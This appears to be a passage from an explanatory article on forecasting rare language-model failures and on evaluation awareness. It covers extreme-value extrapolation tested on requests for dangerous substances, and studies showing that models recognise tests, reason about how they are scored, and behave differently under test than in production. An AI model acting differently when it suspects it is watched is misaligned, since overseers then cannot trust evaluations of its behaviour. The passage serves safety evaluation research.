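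The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, only somewhat better than chance. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the categories that depend on reasoning rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance.

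An outside evaluator could use public conversations to find out roughly which misbehaviours are common. The evaluator might catch a claimed failure rate that was wrong by a factor of ten, but would probably miss one that was wrong by a factor of two. The collection may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since it came from ChatGPT users.

### Failures too rare for the test

Simulation can find only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from small tests in which no failure occurs.

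Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a thousand safe answers and then a harmful one. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one specified harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation. Two requests that both got safe answers in a test may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

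Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let $Q_p(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For a service that will receive $n$ requests, it is a rough forecast of the worst one. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern, in which they rise in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$. The evaluator fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. In terms of the original probabilities, the line is a power law with constants $A$ and $k$:

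$$-\ln Q_p(n)=A\,n^{-k}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold, one request in 10,000 should exceed $10^{-2.7}$, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed $10^{-1.8}$, or about 1.7%. A behaviour that never appeared in the test could therefore have a probability above 1% for the worst of 100,000 requests.

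The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ requests gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when the chance for any single request is low. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, they made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

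The extreme-value method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The lower rate is an advantage because underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. A forecast this rough can still help a developer decide whether a failure that never occurred in testing is likely to appear after release, but it can't support a claim that a service will have three failures a year rather than thirty.

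These forecasts assume that requests in service come from the same distribution as those in the test. In these experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets. The results are therefore good evidence about extrapolating from few requests to many, but they don't show that a forecast would match production traffic. Real attackers adapt when an attempt fails, and if one request in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time, the line fitted to the test results won't reflect it. A beta test with real users would make the two distributions more alike, though the researchers note that it can't account for changes over time.

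Bounding the shift partly solves this problem. If no kind of request is more than Γ times as common in service as in the test, then the probability exceeded by one in $n$ service requests is at most $Q_p(\Gamma n)$. With Γ = 10, the developer in the example would have to plan for 100,000 requests as if there were a million, which raises the forecast for the worst request from 1.7% to about 6.5%. No finite Γ covers a kind of request that the test distribution lacks.

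Williams and colleagues suggest combining related methods with simulation by sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. This could extend their forecasts to rarer failures. It still wouldn't cover failures that arise only when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because the old conversations don't give the new model an occasion to use that ability.

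### Being tested as a condition

A test can also differ from service because the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a ranking score of 0.83 for telling test transcripts from real ones, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

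Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as evaluations, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic. They also measured metagaming, OpenAI's term for a model's reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring it, even if it gets the details wrong. Metagaming appeared in 62% to 76% of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour and in 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, as was the rate at which the model stated in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation. This similarity is a strong argument for simulation, even if simulation has other errors.

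The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, leading the developer to underestimate misbehaviour in service. As evidence, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in production. The test measures whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task, and the production cases came from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*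 (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

Success depended more on what the model thought the test measured than on whether it recognised that it was being tested. The overall success rate was 46.1%. It was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% where it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. A model on guard against such instructions may mistake a genuine warning in a file for one of them and ignore it.

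These figures alone can't establish that the guess caused the failure, since confusing cases might produce both wrong guesses and wrong actions. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Saying only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

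Evidence from another company's model supports this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the exchange as a test of its abilities than when its reasoning treated the exchange as a test of its limits.

A model's belief about the purpose of a task is therefore a condition, like light, with its own error rate and its own share of cases in $P$ and $Q$. Suppose a model respects 20% of warnings when it suspects a prompt-injection test and 60% otherwise. If it suspects a test in half of the test cases and in 5% of production cases, it will respect 40% of warnings in the test and 58% in production, even though the model and both of its error rates are unchanged. An evaluator who didn't record the model's suspicions would conclude that the test had measured its behaviour badly.

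It is uncertain how much of OpenAI's gap this explains. The researchers matched test cases to production cases only roughly, so the production warnings may have been clearer or easier to obey. Six models from one company are also a small sample. A mismatch can also exist when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that believes a cybersecurity exercise is real but later works in a setting that the exercise didn't reproduce.

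Recording the condition is also difficult because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the openly available models it examined, so it looked for signs in their internal activity. Anthropic does something similar. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company's reviewers linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't use the 43% to adjust a forecast.

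More realistic tests may help only for a while. Infobae reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models detects tests more easily, so a new model may recognize a test that its predecessor did not. Models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if the imitated tools return inconsistent results. A developer who repeats a simulation with a new model should therefore measure evaluation awareness again before trusting the resulting failure rates.

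A developer can't turn scores on the warnings test into forecasts by adding a fixed correction, because the gap varied too much between the six models. Adding 24 points, the middle of the range of gaps, to every score would still leave some forecasts wrong by more than 13 points.
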